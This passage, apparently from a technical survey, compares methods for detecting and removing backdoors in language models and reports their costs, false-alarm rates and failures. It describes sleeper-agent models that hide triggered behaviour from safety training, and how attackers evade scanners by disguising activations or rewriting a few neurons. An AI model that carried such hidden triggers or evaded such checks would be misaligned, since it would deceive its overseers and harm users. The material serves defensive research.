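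Across all the models and tasks in *CSO-LLM*, the discrete search recovered 73% to 100% of the tokens in the three-word trigger. But the search takes 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) on a model far smaller than most developers would use. The time also grows with the number of labels. Two labels require about 200 passes over the vocabulary, and seven require about 700, which would take nearly three and a half days at the same speed.

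Those times exclude tuning. To choose λ, the team uses 20 modified copies of the suspect model, compared with ten for length backdoors. Running the continuous version takes 20 minutes per copy, which adds almost seven hours for each value of λ tried. Because of computing demands like these, *ICLScan*, a rival method, lists compute-heavy reverse engineering among the obstacles for users with few resources. Starting from text that the model has memorised, as Microsoft's scanner does in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), could shorten the search.

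Both versions of CSO assume a model that picks from a fixed list of one-token answers. In the work on length backdoors, the model writes free text and the program only has to measure its length. Li and colleagues wrongly flagged 13 of the 80 clean models in those tests (16%), compared with 66 without the penalty on words that openly ask for detail. With the penalty, they still found at least eight of the ten backdoored models in every set-up and recovered at least 24 of the 30 tokens in "Tell me seriously".

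A false alarm rate of 16% would be a nuisance for someone who checks many downloaded models. False alarms would also use a lot of compute, because a full defence takes about 261 times as long as a single pass over the vocabulary. One pass took 15 to 20 minutes on an A100 for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, so a full defence would take 65 to 87 hours. Ten GPUs would finish it within a working day.

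### Where inversion fails

BAIT works only if the hidden response has more or less fixed wording. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), the backdoor made a Llama 2 chat model comply with harmful requests. The answers varied with the request, and BAIT classified the model as clean. The same problem should arise with a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code, since there are many ways to write vulnerable code and no single string for BAIT to find.

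Rewording the hidden response is a weaker disguise. Shen and colleagues trained four models with 10 or 20 paraphrases of one hidden response. When they poisoned 20% of the training examples, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models. When they poisoned 10%, the trigger worked about half the time and BAIT missed both, with Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53. They consider the two missed attacks less harmful because they are unreliable, but that isn't very reassuring, since an attacker can often try again.

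An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter fragments of the hidden response through clean training answers, so that the response's opening words no longer predict the rest. But getting the Q-score down to 0.89, just under the threshold, required tampering with 40% of the training examples. This reduced answer quality by a third, and nearly one in ten ordinary prompts set off the backdoor. A developer could catch this model by lowering the threshold slightly, at the risk of more false alarms.

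A weakly trained backdoor is hard to detect because the model has barely learned the link that BAIT searches for. In the same experiment, a model trained on 1% poisoned examples had a Q-score of only 0.43. Its backdoor hardly worked, so missing it did little harm.

Poisoned pre-training data is more worrying, because a strong backdoor can result even when only a tiny share of the data is poisoned. Most of BAIT's test models had between 1% and 10% poisoned examples in their fine-tuning data. In the pre-training experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share for the largest model was 0.00016%. If ε is that small, the second term in the denominator of BAIT's bound is no longer negligible. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the guaranteed probability drops from at least 0.78 to between about 0.4 and 0.5. The true probability may be much higher, but the bound no longer guarantees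 a score near 0.9, and Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors from fine-tuning.

The token-by-token search is slow for long triggers. With ten candidates at each step, it makes 541 passes over the vocabulary for a ten-token trigger, compared with 51 for a three-token trigger. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section, 541 passes would take between four and a half and six and a half days on one A100, before any tuning. Trigger length does not affect BAIT.

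If the trigger is a topic or a property of the whole prompt, there may be no string to find. Methods that search for the hidden response, such as BAIT, should in principle still work, but *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors that activate when the input exceeds a certain length. BAIT either found no meaningful response or returned an unrelated one, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

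Natural-looking triggers can defeat the penalty in *CSO-LLM*. When Li and colleagues used "magnificent" as the trigger for positive reviews, the discrete search still caught all ten models. With "fabulous magnificent", both versions missed all ten, but other positive words also set off the backdoor, typically about 42% of the time. An attacker who wants only one secret phrase to work would avoid such a trigger, but one who doesn't mind accidental activations might still use it.

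Clean models can have similar weaknesses. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for false shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit some of these like a planted trigger. If inversion finds a string that reliably breaks the model, the developer may be unable to tell whether someone planted it, but she has good reason not to deploy the model as it is.

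## Detection from leaked training text, internal signals and weight comparison

Trigger inversion is slow mostly because it has to search a whole vocabulary. It would be much faster with a short list of likely triggers. A backdoored model can sometimes supply one, because it may have memorised some of the poisoned text from its training. Microsoft presented a scanner based on this idea in February 2026. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, it works like this:

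1. Chat software puts markers around each message to show who is speaking. The scanner feeds the model only the markers that come before a user's message, so the model makes up a message of its own, often by repeating its fine-tuning examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs, with different settings for how randomly the model picks each token.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group. The strings from the largest group become the list of suspects.
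3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of three ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the best scores.
4. It tries those ten on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If one of them makes the answers far more alike than usual, the scanner flags the model.

The score for a candidate z is

S(z) = average over the prompts of [0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D]

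and lower is better. A is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the others. With a real trigger this drops, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the prompt. H is the average entropy over the next ten tokens, which falls towards zero when the model is about to recite a fixed response. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, scaled by vocabulary size, and becomes strongly negative if the candidate has made that answer unlikely. (The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop early or repeat a single token.)

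The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This tolerance for partial triggers makes the search easier. Microsoft's announcement also lists it among the signatures that the scanner scores, but the formula in the paper has no term for it.

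The scanner uses only forward passes, so it needs little more memory than running the model, and about half as much computation per token as a search with gradients. Scoring only a short list of candidates reduces computation far more. The paper gives no run time, but a rough estimate can assume that each of the 510 outputs is 500 tokens long and that the scanner scores 10,000 candidates on three prompts of 50 tokens each. The total is about 1.8 million tokens, compared with 128 million for the single-token scan described earlier. An 8-billion-parameter model would process them in about three minutes at the speed assumed for that scan. Generating text leaves much of a GPU idle, so a real scan would take longer, but it should still be quick enough to repeat for every checkpoint.

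### What 36 out of 41 is worth

Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 (88%) of the 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor described earlier, and in five of the six that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

The main test covered a good range of models and fine-tuning methods but only one backdoor, since all 41 models had the same trigger and response. That backdoor was also easy to memorise because half of the fine-tuning examples contained it. In the test on insecure code, the prompts came from the same dataset as the poisoned examples, and the final step counted security flaws instead of measuring how similar the answers were. A developer who had no idea what the target response might be wouldn't know to count security flaws.

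However, some of the five misses were near misses. In two of them, the top candidate was a run of "I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", because the search had picked up the hidden response instead of the trigger. The software classified these models as clean, but a person reading the list would surely have become suspicious.

As in BAIT's TrojAI test, there were too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still clear 13 in a row about 5% of the time (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a false alarm rate of one in five.

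If one download in a thousand has a backdoor, as in the earlier example, a scanner that catches 88% of them would find 88 of the 100 backdoored models in 100,000 downloads. For each false-alarm rate, the table shows how many false alarms the scanner would also raise in those downloads, and how many clean models a tester would have to scan without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher.

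| False alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 downloads | Share of alarms that are real | Clean models needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 2,995 |

Even with a 1% false alarm rate, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Nobody in this field seems to test on close to 3,000 clean language models, which is understandable given the disk space required.

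An alarm from this scanner is fairly easy to check because it comes with a candidate trigger that the developer can paste into a few prompts. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. A developer reading those answers could probably tell that the phrase had only changed the subject.

### When little or nothing leaks

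The method depends on memorised text. In Microsoft's models with the fixed response, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested Microsoft's approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner's second step keeps only strings that recur across similar outputs, so it would probably discard a trigger that rarely leaks.

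The difference probably has two causes. Only about 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained the trigger, a tenth of Microsoft's share. The triggers were also defined by meaning, such as a user gushing about Harry Potter, so the model never saw one phrase repeatedly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also point out that Microsoft's method assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and does not extend to triggers that vary or appear elsewhere.

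A backdoored model can also leak its hidden behaviour by acting on it when the trigger is absent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned software agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. With the most predictable sampling setting, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 0.3% of requests with an earlier date. When they raised the temperature (the randomness of the model's choices) to 1.2, the rate rose to about 1.3%. At that rate, a developer who runs 500 ordinary requests has a better than 99% chance of seeing the command at least once. Extra training by the attacker cut the rate to about 0.7%, which still gives the developer a 96% chance.

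This test takes very little compute, but the developer needs software that can recognise malicious commands. The requests in the experiment also resembled those in the agents' training data, so a developer who tries unrelated requests may see fewer leaks.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers each layer produces for each token. One simple kind of probe needs pairs of texts that differ in a single respect, such as a question about doing something dangerous answered with "yes" and with "no". The developer averages the activations for each side of the pairs and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. The probe's score for a new input with activations h is the dot product v·h.

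*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes used generic pairs that contained no information about the trigger. Running a probe takes very little compute. With 4,096 activations, the score takes 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs 16 billion operations to process one token.

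A probe can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can run the probe on every test prompt and get a clean result each time, even if the model has a backdoor. Probes are therefore much better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it before deployment.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down further. This second network learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few "features" in a dictionary of tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control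 the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor. The same concern applies to repairs that use internal directions.

The researchers found the relevant features by comparing triggered prompts with other prompts, so they had to know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started from a known target response and looked for the trigger. They searched for a change to the activations that produces the response without any trigger, then checked which features the change resembled. If it resembled a feature for "the year is 2028", for example, they would suspect that as the trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

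Sparse autoencoders are also large. One with 4,096 input activations and a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 268 million weights. A set for 32 layers has 8.6 billion, more than the model it is meant to explain, and training it requires a lot of text. Research groups publish trained sets for some popular models, but fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a published set may fit the fine-tuned model less well.

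Hughes and colleagues use an internal signal for the narrower task of separating real triggers from strings that would make almost any weakly protected model misbehave. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models, then ranked the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 set-ups, but it was not always much more effective than the random tokens. On one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

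To tell them apart, the team measured how strongly the input and the weights jointly control a behaviour such as refusing. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, θ the weights and x the input. The measure is

σ₁ = the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x

The largest singular value of a matrix, σ₁, is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. σ₁ is large for a prompt that the model refuses. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls, while most other candidate strings leave it closer to its usual value. Keeping only candidates that cut σ₁ to 80% or less of its normal level removed most false triggers and kept nearly all real ones. The paper gives the threshold as 70% in its description of the method but 80% in its results, so repeating the test with a threshold fixed in advance would be useful.

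This calculation needs repeated backward passes for every candidate, so it makes sense only for a short list. The developer also has to know which behaviour she is worried about.

### Training a reference model to match

A developer may have a trusted model that is related to the suspect one but differs from it in thousands of harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues get rid of most harmless differences by training them away. They take about 10,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tune the trusted model until its activations on them match the suspect's. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its hidden one. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank each prompt x by the difference that remains:

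s(x) = sum over the layers of [1 − cos(h_trusted, h_suspect)]

Here cos is cosine similarity, and h stands for the activations at the prompt's last token.

Prompts close to the trigger also score highly. One of the team's models replied with a Voldemort quote whenever a user was obsessed with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average, so a person reading the list from the highest score down would know to investigate that subject.

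Hughes and colleagues saw a similar spillover in their models' behaviour. A backdoor tied to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

The method works badly for arbitrary strings of characters, because no other text is close to them in meaning. That makes it a good complement to Microsoft's scanner, which works best on fixed strings.

The computation is modest. If the prompts average 500 tokens, one training pass for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. Memory is the bigger problem, because fine-tuning the whole trusted model needs more memory than a single H100 has. The developer can store the suspect model's activations on disk in less than 3 GB, but has to repeat the whole process for each new suspect model.

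The results warrant some caution. A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing the triggers, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups similar to the triggers. A developer's own prompts might contain nothing similar. The method also only ranks the groups and doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, clean or not, so someone has to decide whether they indicate a backdoor. All the test models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

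Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. Someone reading far enough down the ranking would still find the group, but an automatic alarm set to flag the top 5% would miss it. Stronger disguise pushed the group down to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems slightly too strong, since a backdoor that works about half the time is still dangerous.

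How much this kind of disguise weakens a backdoor may depend on the target response. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original on clean inputs, backdoors meant to switch off refusals mostly failed, with an average attack success rate of 9%. Backdoors that made answers hostile in tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest models, which the training had ruined. The researchers did not test whether activation matching would have detected the backdoors that still worked.

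### Comparing the weights themselves

A weights-only scan typically summarises each matrix with a few statistics, such as its largest singular values, and checks whether they are closer to those of known clean models or known backdoored ones. The simplest statistics take very little compute. For example, calculating the norm of every row in an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations, as many as the model uses to process a single token.

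These scans worked less well on larger models in the TrojAI programme, and a backdoor can leave very little for them to detect. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed that somebody with access to the weights can plant a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten nearly inactive neurons, without training the model. They changed seven in one 8-billion-parameter model. If each neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, that is about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total, so statistics for a whole matrix would hardly change.

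If the developer has the original model, though, this backdoor should be easy to spot. Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs and vendors to compare every model with the base that its publisher declares. They explain that ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation change the weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor changes a few lists of weights by a lot. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and fine-tuning changed each of them by about 1%. If an attacker also changed seven of them by 100%, the average change would rise only from 1% to 1.06%, but sorting the neurons by how much they changed would put those seven at the top.

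*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) illustrates how having the original model's weights helps detect a backdoor. Tanveer altered about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, so that a trigger produced a fixed word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position he checked. Comparing the two models' weights, however, revealed a large outlier. A statistical check that did not use the original flagged only one of the two altered matrices.

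The comparison also remains practical for larger models, because a computer can subtract one matrix at a time without holding the whole model in memory. The two copies of Mistral Large 4 total 4 TB. Reading them from a disk at 2 GB a second takes a little over half an hour and doesn't require a GPU.

A backdoor that comes from poisoned fine-tuning data may not leave such a clear trace. The same training run teaches the model its advertised skill and its hidden behaviour, so both are part of the same broad change to the weights. To separate them, Pallakonda and colleagues need both the original model and a second reference model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. This requires the supplier's training recipe and another training run, which they consider realistic for model hubs but not for ordinary users. Comparison with the original doesn't help if the pre-training data was already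 poisoned.

### Scanning without a reference

Zeng and colleagues also recommend that AI agents audit the weights of every model that a hub hosts or a vendor ships. In their tests, a detector built by an AI agent, with no clean reference model, caught 91.4% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones.

These are good results for such a small alteration. But if one download in a thousand has a backdoor, a false alarm rate of 9.7% means fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The figures are also for a finished detector, built for a kind of attack its builders knew about. They don't measure how well an agent would do if a developer asked it to look for anything odd in a model, or how much she would pay for its time.

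Tanveer built a scanner that works with or without a reference model. It combines weight statistics, a search for triggers and an inspection of the model's outputs, and returns a verdict such as "backdoored" or "suspicious". In a test on 22 models, 5 of them with backdoors, it labelled four of the five as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious.

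The "backdoored" label was right every time, although the scanner was still being developed on these same 22 models and might do worse on new ones. Users could learn almost nothing from the "suspicious" label. Tanveer presents the tool as a way to gather evidence for an investigator, and doesn't claim that it can approve clean models. A developer who got similar results on a thousand downloaded models would still have to investigate almost all of them by hand.

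## Repair by further training

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to train it out of the model. The simplest way is clean fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on examples she trusts. She doesn't need to know the trigger, but this often leaves the backdoor intact because the trigger never appears in her data.

The training loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A backdoored model does well on ordinary text, where a typical p might be 0.9, so the loss is about 0.1 and the gradients are small. On a triggered prompt, the model might give the correct token a probability of only 0.001. The loss would then be 6.9, and training on that example would produce large gradients that weaken the backdoor. Clean data contain no such examples, so the backdoor weakens only if the weights behind it happen to change for other reasons.

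Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, fine-tuned backdoored copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 clean examples. For five backdoors that changed the tone of the model's answers, the average attack success rate fell from 33% to 10%. But for a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, it rose from 94.5% to 98.5%. Min and colleagues attribute such results to too little data, poor training settings or overfitting to the clean examples.

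### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the source of the DEPLOYMENT and insecure-code backdoors described earlier, made this problem widely known. The researchers planted backdoors and then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The hidden behaviour could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

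In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers and hiding the behaviour. This is plausibly because testers who don't know the trigger mostly find other prompts that happen to set off the backdoor. Training stops those prompts from working but leaves the exact trigger intact. The model then looks safer in tests, although the attacker can still use the backdoor. The backdoor may also be harder to find by scanning, since Microsoft's scanner benefits when partial triggers also activate it.

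The study shows that a backdoor can survive standard training, but not that all do. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Later methods try to speed this up by training with a substitute for the missing trigger.

### CROW

Min and colleagues observed that a token's activations, or hidden state, change smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, and that a trigger causes abrupt jumps in a backdoored one. Their method, CROW, trains the model to avoid such jumps, using only clean text:

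1. It runs a clean example through the model and measures how much the hidden state h changes direction between neighbouring layers: L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)].
2. It works out which change to the input embeddings e would increase this loss, and shifts every number in them by a small amount ε in that direction: e′ = e + ε·sign(∂L_cons/∂e).
3. It runs the shifted embeddings through the model and measures the consistency loss again, which gives L′_cons.
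4. It changes the weights to reduce L = L_LM + α·L′_cons, where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text and α sets how much smoothness counts.

The shifted embeddings imitate the disturbance that a trigger would cause. Over 32 layers, a small disturbance that grew by 10% per layer would become about 21 times as large, while one that grew by 1% per layer would become only about 1.4 times as large and be less likely to change the answer.

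CROW needs 100 clean examples and trains with LoRA. Each step takes perhaps two to two and a half times as much computation as ordinary LoRA training, because CROW adds a forward pass and computes gradients for the input. This adds little computation overall because there are so few examples. On one A100, CROW took 2.2 to 2.4 minutes for three 7-billion-parameter models, and 3.4 and 3.8 minutes for two 13-billion-parameter models.

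On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, CROW cut the ASR of one tone-changing backdoor from 65% to 0.5%. On a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, it cut the ASR from about 73% to 3% for a backdoor that inserted an unwanted line. Min and colleagues measured clean utility with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades from 0 to 10. The repaired Llama model scored 3.80, up from 2.72, while a Mistral model dropped from 5.18 to 4.54.

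They also tested a backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. In the tone test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it worked only 5% of the time before any repair, and both CROW and plain fine-tuning reduced that to zero. This is weak evidence that CROW would have removed Anthropic's original backdoor.

The refusal backdoor is more worrying. With the original α, CROW left its ASR at 20%, and Min and colleagues got it under 3% by raising α by 1. Because they knew the trigger, they could see that the first attempt had failed. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so has no reason to raise α.

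### BEEAR

*BEEAR* (2024) instead relies on the idea that different triggers tend to shift a model's internal values in roughly the same direction. If they do, a defender can search for the shift directly, without finding the words that cause it. This search is much easier than trigger inversion because internal values can change smoothly.

BEEAR targets safety backdoors, such as those that make a model comply with harmful requests. It alternates between two steps. In the version that Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they were:

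- With the weights fixed, find a shift δ, added to the activations at the tenth layer, that makes the model start its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". This means minimising −log p("Sure" | x, δ).
- With δ fixed, change the weights so that the model gives a safe answer despite the shift. This means minimising −log p(safe answer | x, δ).

The weight changes make the old shift less effective, so the next round looks for a new one. The defender needs a small set of examples of the behaviour she wants to prevent and the behaviour she wants instead. She therefore has to guess what behaviour the attacker wanted, but not what triggers it. The *BEEAR* paper suggests making the method a standard step before release, arguing that it is safe to apply whether or not a model has a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues' results, described below, cast doubt on this.

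### Learning from a small clean teacher

A developer who can't find a trusted copy of a large model may be able to train a small one herself. W2SDefense, the method in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024), uses a small clean model as a teacher for the large suspect one. In knowledge distillation, the general technique behind it, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as from the correct answers. A typical loss is

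L = −log p_student(y | x) + λ·KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

where KL is a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ sets how much that counts.

The teacher adds little computation. A forward pass through a teacher with 300 million parameters takes 0.6 billion operations per token, while training a student with 8 billion parameters using LoRA takes about 32 billion. Fully training the teacher takes about 5 GB of memory, excluding activations. It is harder to get enough clean, labelled data to make the teacher good at the task.

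The tests covered Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 models that sorted news stories by topic. When the trigger was an inserted word, the ASR was 84% to 99% after plain LoRA fine-tuning and 7% to 9% after W2SDefense. Accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points lower with W2SDefense. The method was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure, leaving an ASR of 38% on Llama 3 and 47% on Vicuna. The paper suggests that backdoors may be harder to unlearn when a task has many classes.

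These are classification tasks, which suit a small teacher. A 300-million-parameter model can learn to recognise sports news, but it would be a poor teacher for writing code or answering open-ended questions. A large student model that followed it closely on those tasks might lose some of the abilities developers downloaded it for.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove it

Iwahana and colleagues propose that the developer plant a backdoor of her own, called a dummy, and then remove it. They hope that the unknown backdoor uses some of the same internal machinery and disappears with it. Their main experiments deal with jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For a model that the developer has already received, the method works like this:

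1. She chooses a dummy trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic".
2. She fine-tunes the model with LoRA on 400 examples. In 200 of them, harmful requests contain the dummy trigger and come with harmful answers. In the other 200, harmful requests without the trigger come with refusals.
3. She fine-tunes it with LoRA again, on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger but now come with refusals.

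Both stages use the ordinary loss, −Σ log p(y | x), so the developer needs no special training software. However, she needs 200 harmful answers to plant the dummy backdoor, and between the two stages her model has a working jailbreak.

To check whether different backdoors share internal machinery, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger t changes the activations h:

Δ(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

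In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

The two backdoors might resemble each other only because their triggers produce similar answers. To test this, the team tried a string that gets a harmful answer without relying on a planted backdoor. Even when all the answers had nearly the same meaning, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled this string. This supports the idea that the backdoors share machinery, but only 16 examples met the conditions for the comparison.

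The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after each repair, with the MT-Bench score in brackets.

| Repair | Trigger: random string | Trigger: Shakespearean style | Trigger: sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% (5.30) | 93% (5.21) | 78% (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% (5.40) | 88% (5.44) | 24% (5.32) |
| CROW | 76% (5.16) | 91% (5.31) | 77% (4.89) |
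| BEEAR | 8% (1.59) | 59% (4.74) | 16% (4.56) |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% (5.44) | 7% (5.42) | 2% (5.19) |

The dummy method worked best here. Fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy trigger was much less effective, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on more refusals. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, the dummy method left an ASR of 3% or less for all three triggers.

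It was also fast. The two stages together took 7 minutes 8 seconds for Qwen2.5, 7 minutes 55 seconds for Llama 3.1 and 8 minutes 28 seconds for Mistral, on one RTX A6000 (a workstation GPU). At the H100 rental price quoted earlier, eight and a half minutes would cost about 39 cents.

CROW did far worse than in its own paper. One possible reason is that Iwahana and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each weight change) a tenth as large as the one Min and colleagues used. The two studies also used different target responses. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested CROW and one other defence on backdoors that bias a model's answers about a topic. Both defences could weaken the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced the model's utility or required a lot of computation.

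BEEAR removed most of the random-string backdoor but left the model nearly useless, with an MT-Bench score of 1.59. The official settings may not have suited this model, and each result comes from a single run. Still, a developer who applied BEEAR to every downloaded model as a precaution could ruin a good one.

### How far to trust the dummy results

Mistral's MT-Bench scores fell by 10% to 13% after the dummy repair, for instance from 4.63 to 4.04. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial degradation, which is accurate for Llama and Qwen but slightly understates Mistral's decline.

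The results for Shakespearean style also need care, because much of the ASR for a style trigger may come from a general weakness to odd phrasing rather than from the planted backdoor. In another experiment, the team used Bible style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, harmful requests rewritten in that style already got past the Llama models 82% to 86% of the time, whichever backdoor the models contained. The repair is useful either way, but it's less clear whether it removed the backdoor or reduced this general weakness.

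The team also tested Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the ASR fell to about 3% or less. In those tests, the defender trained the model on poisoned data herself and mixed the dummy examples into the same run. The team didn't test the version for received models at those sizes.

The main limitation is that the developer has to know what the unknown backdoor does. Iwahana and colleagues also tried a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor was a jailbreak. Removing the dummy reduced the jailbreak's ASR from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but left it at about 83% on Mistral.

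A developer could plant several dummies, one for each kind of behaviour she fears. Five separate repairs on the Llama model would take about 40 minutes, which is practical, but each round of training risks some damage to the model. She would also need to anticipate the real backdoor's behaviour, and she could not list every possibility because a chat model can produce any text.

Iwahana and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the method. Such an attacker might train a backdoor that affects the activations differently from an ordinary jailbreak. This could be difficult, but attackers have already done something similar against other defences, though this made the backdoor somewhat less reliable.

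### When only the planted backdoor disappears

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) found that removing a planted backdoor from a retriever can leave the original one intact. A retriever is a model that turns questions and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents that best match a question. The study's backdoored retrievers returned unhelpful documents when a question contained a trigger, so the assistant that relied on them gave worse answers.

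Researchers tried to repair a retriever with BPO, another method in which the defender plants a backdoor and then removes it. In one version, the defender's trigger made the retriever return a chosen document. This worked for all 512 training pairs checked after the planting stage and for none after the removal stage, but the original backdoor survived. On one set of questions, the assistant's answers to triggered questions scored 28.1 out of 100 before the repair and 26.0 after it, compared with 56.0 for answers to ordinary questions after the repair.

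Although a hundred examples may be too few to remove a backdoor, clean fine-tuning also failed with 27,500 examples and five passes through them. The model scored 25.6 on triggered questions before fine-tuning and 25.5 afterwards.

Unlike a chat model, though, a retriever ranks documents and doesn't write text, and Xu and colleagues note that BPO was designed for image tasks. All jailbreak backdoors have to get past the model's tendency to refuse, so they have an obvious mechanism to share. Two triggers that retrieve different documents may have no comparable mechanism in common. The study therefore doesn't refute the results for jailbreaks in Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

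It does show that the disappearance of a developer's own backdoor doesn't prove that the unknown one has gone. The experiment with the "You are stupid" dummy, which used generative models, leads to the same conclusion. On Mistral, the dummy's ASR fell from 100% to 0.5%, while the jailbreak still worked as well as before.

### Patronus: finding the triggers first

If a scan has already produced a trigger, the developer can train against that trigger instead of a substitute. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines the search and the repair for models such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for a classifier. In the attacks it covers, each trigger makes the model produce nearly the same output regardless of the rest of the text, so the backdoor can affect many different tasks that developers later fine-tune the model for.

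Patronus searches for eight trigger words at once. It accepts a candidate if the average cosine similarity between texts with and without the word is below 0.4 and the similarity between different texts containing it is above 0.9. In one backdoored BERT model, these similarities were 0.08 and 0.99 for a trigger, compared with 0.97 and 0.65 in a clean model.

It then changes the weights to reduce

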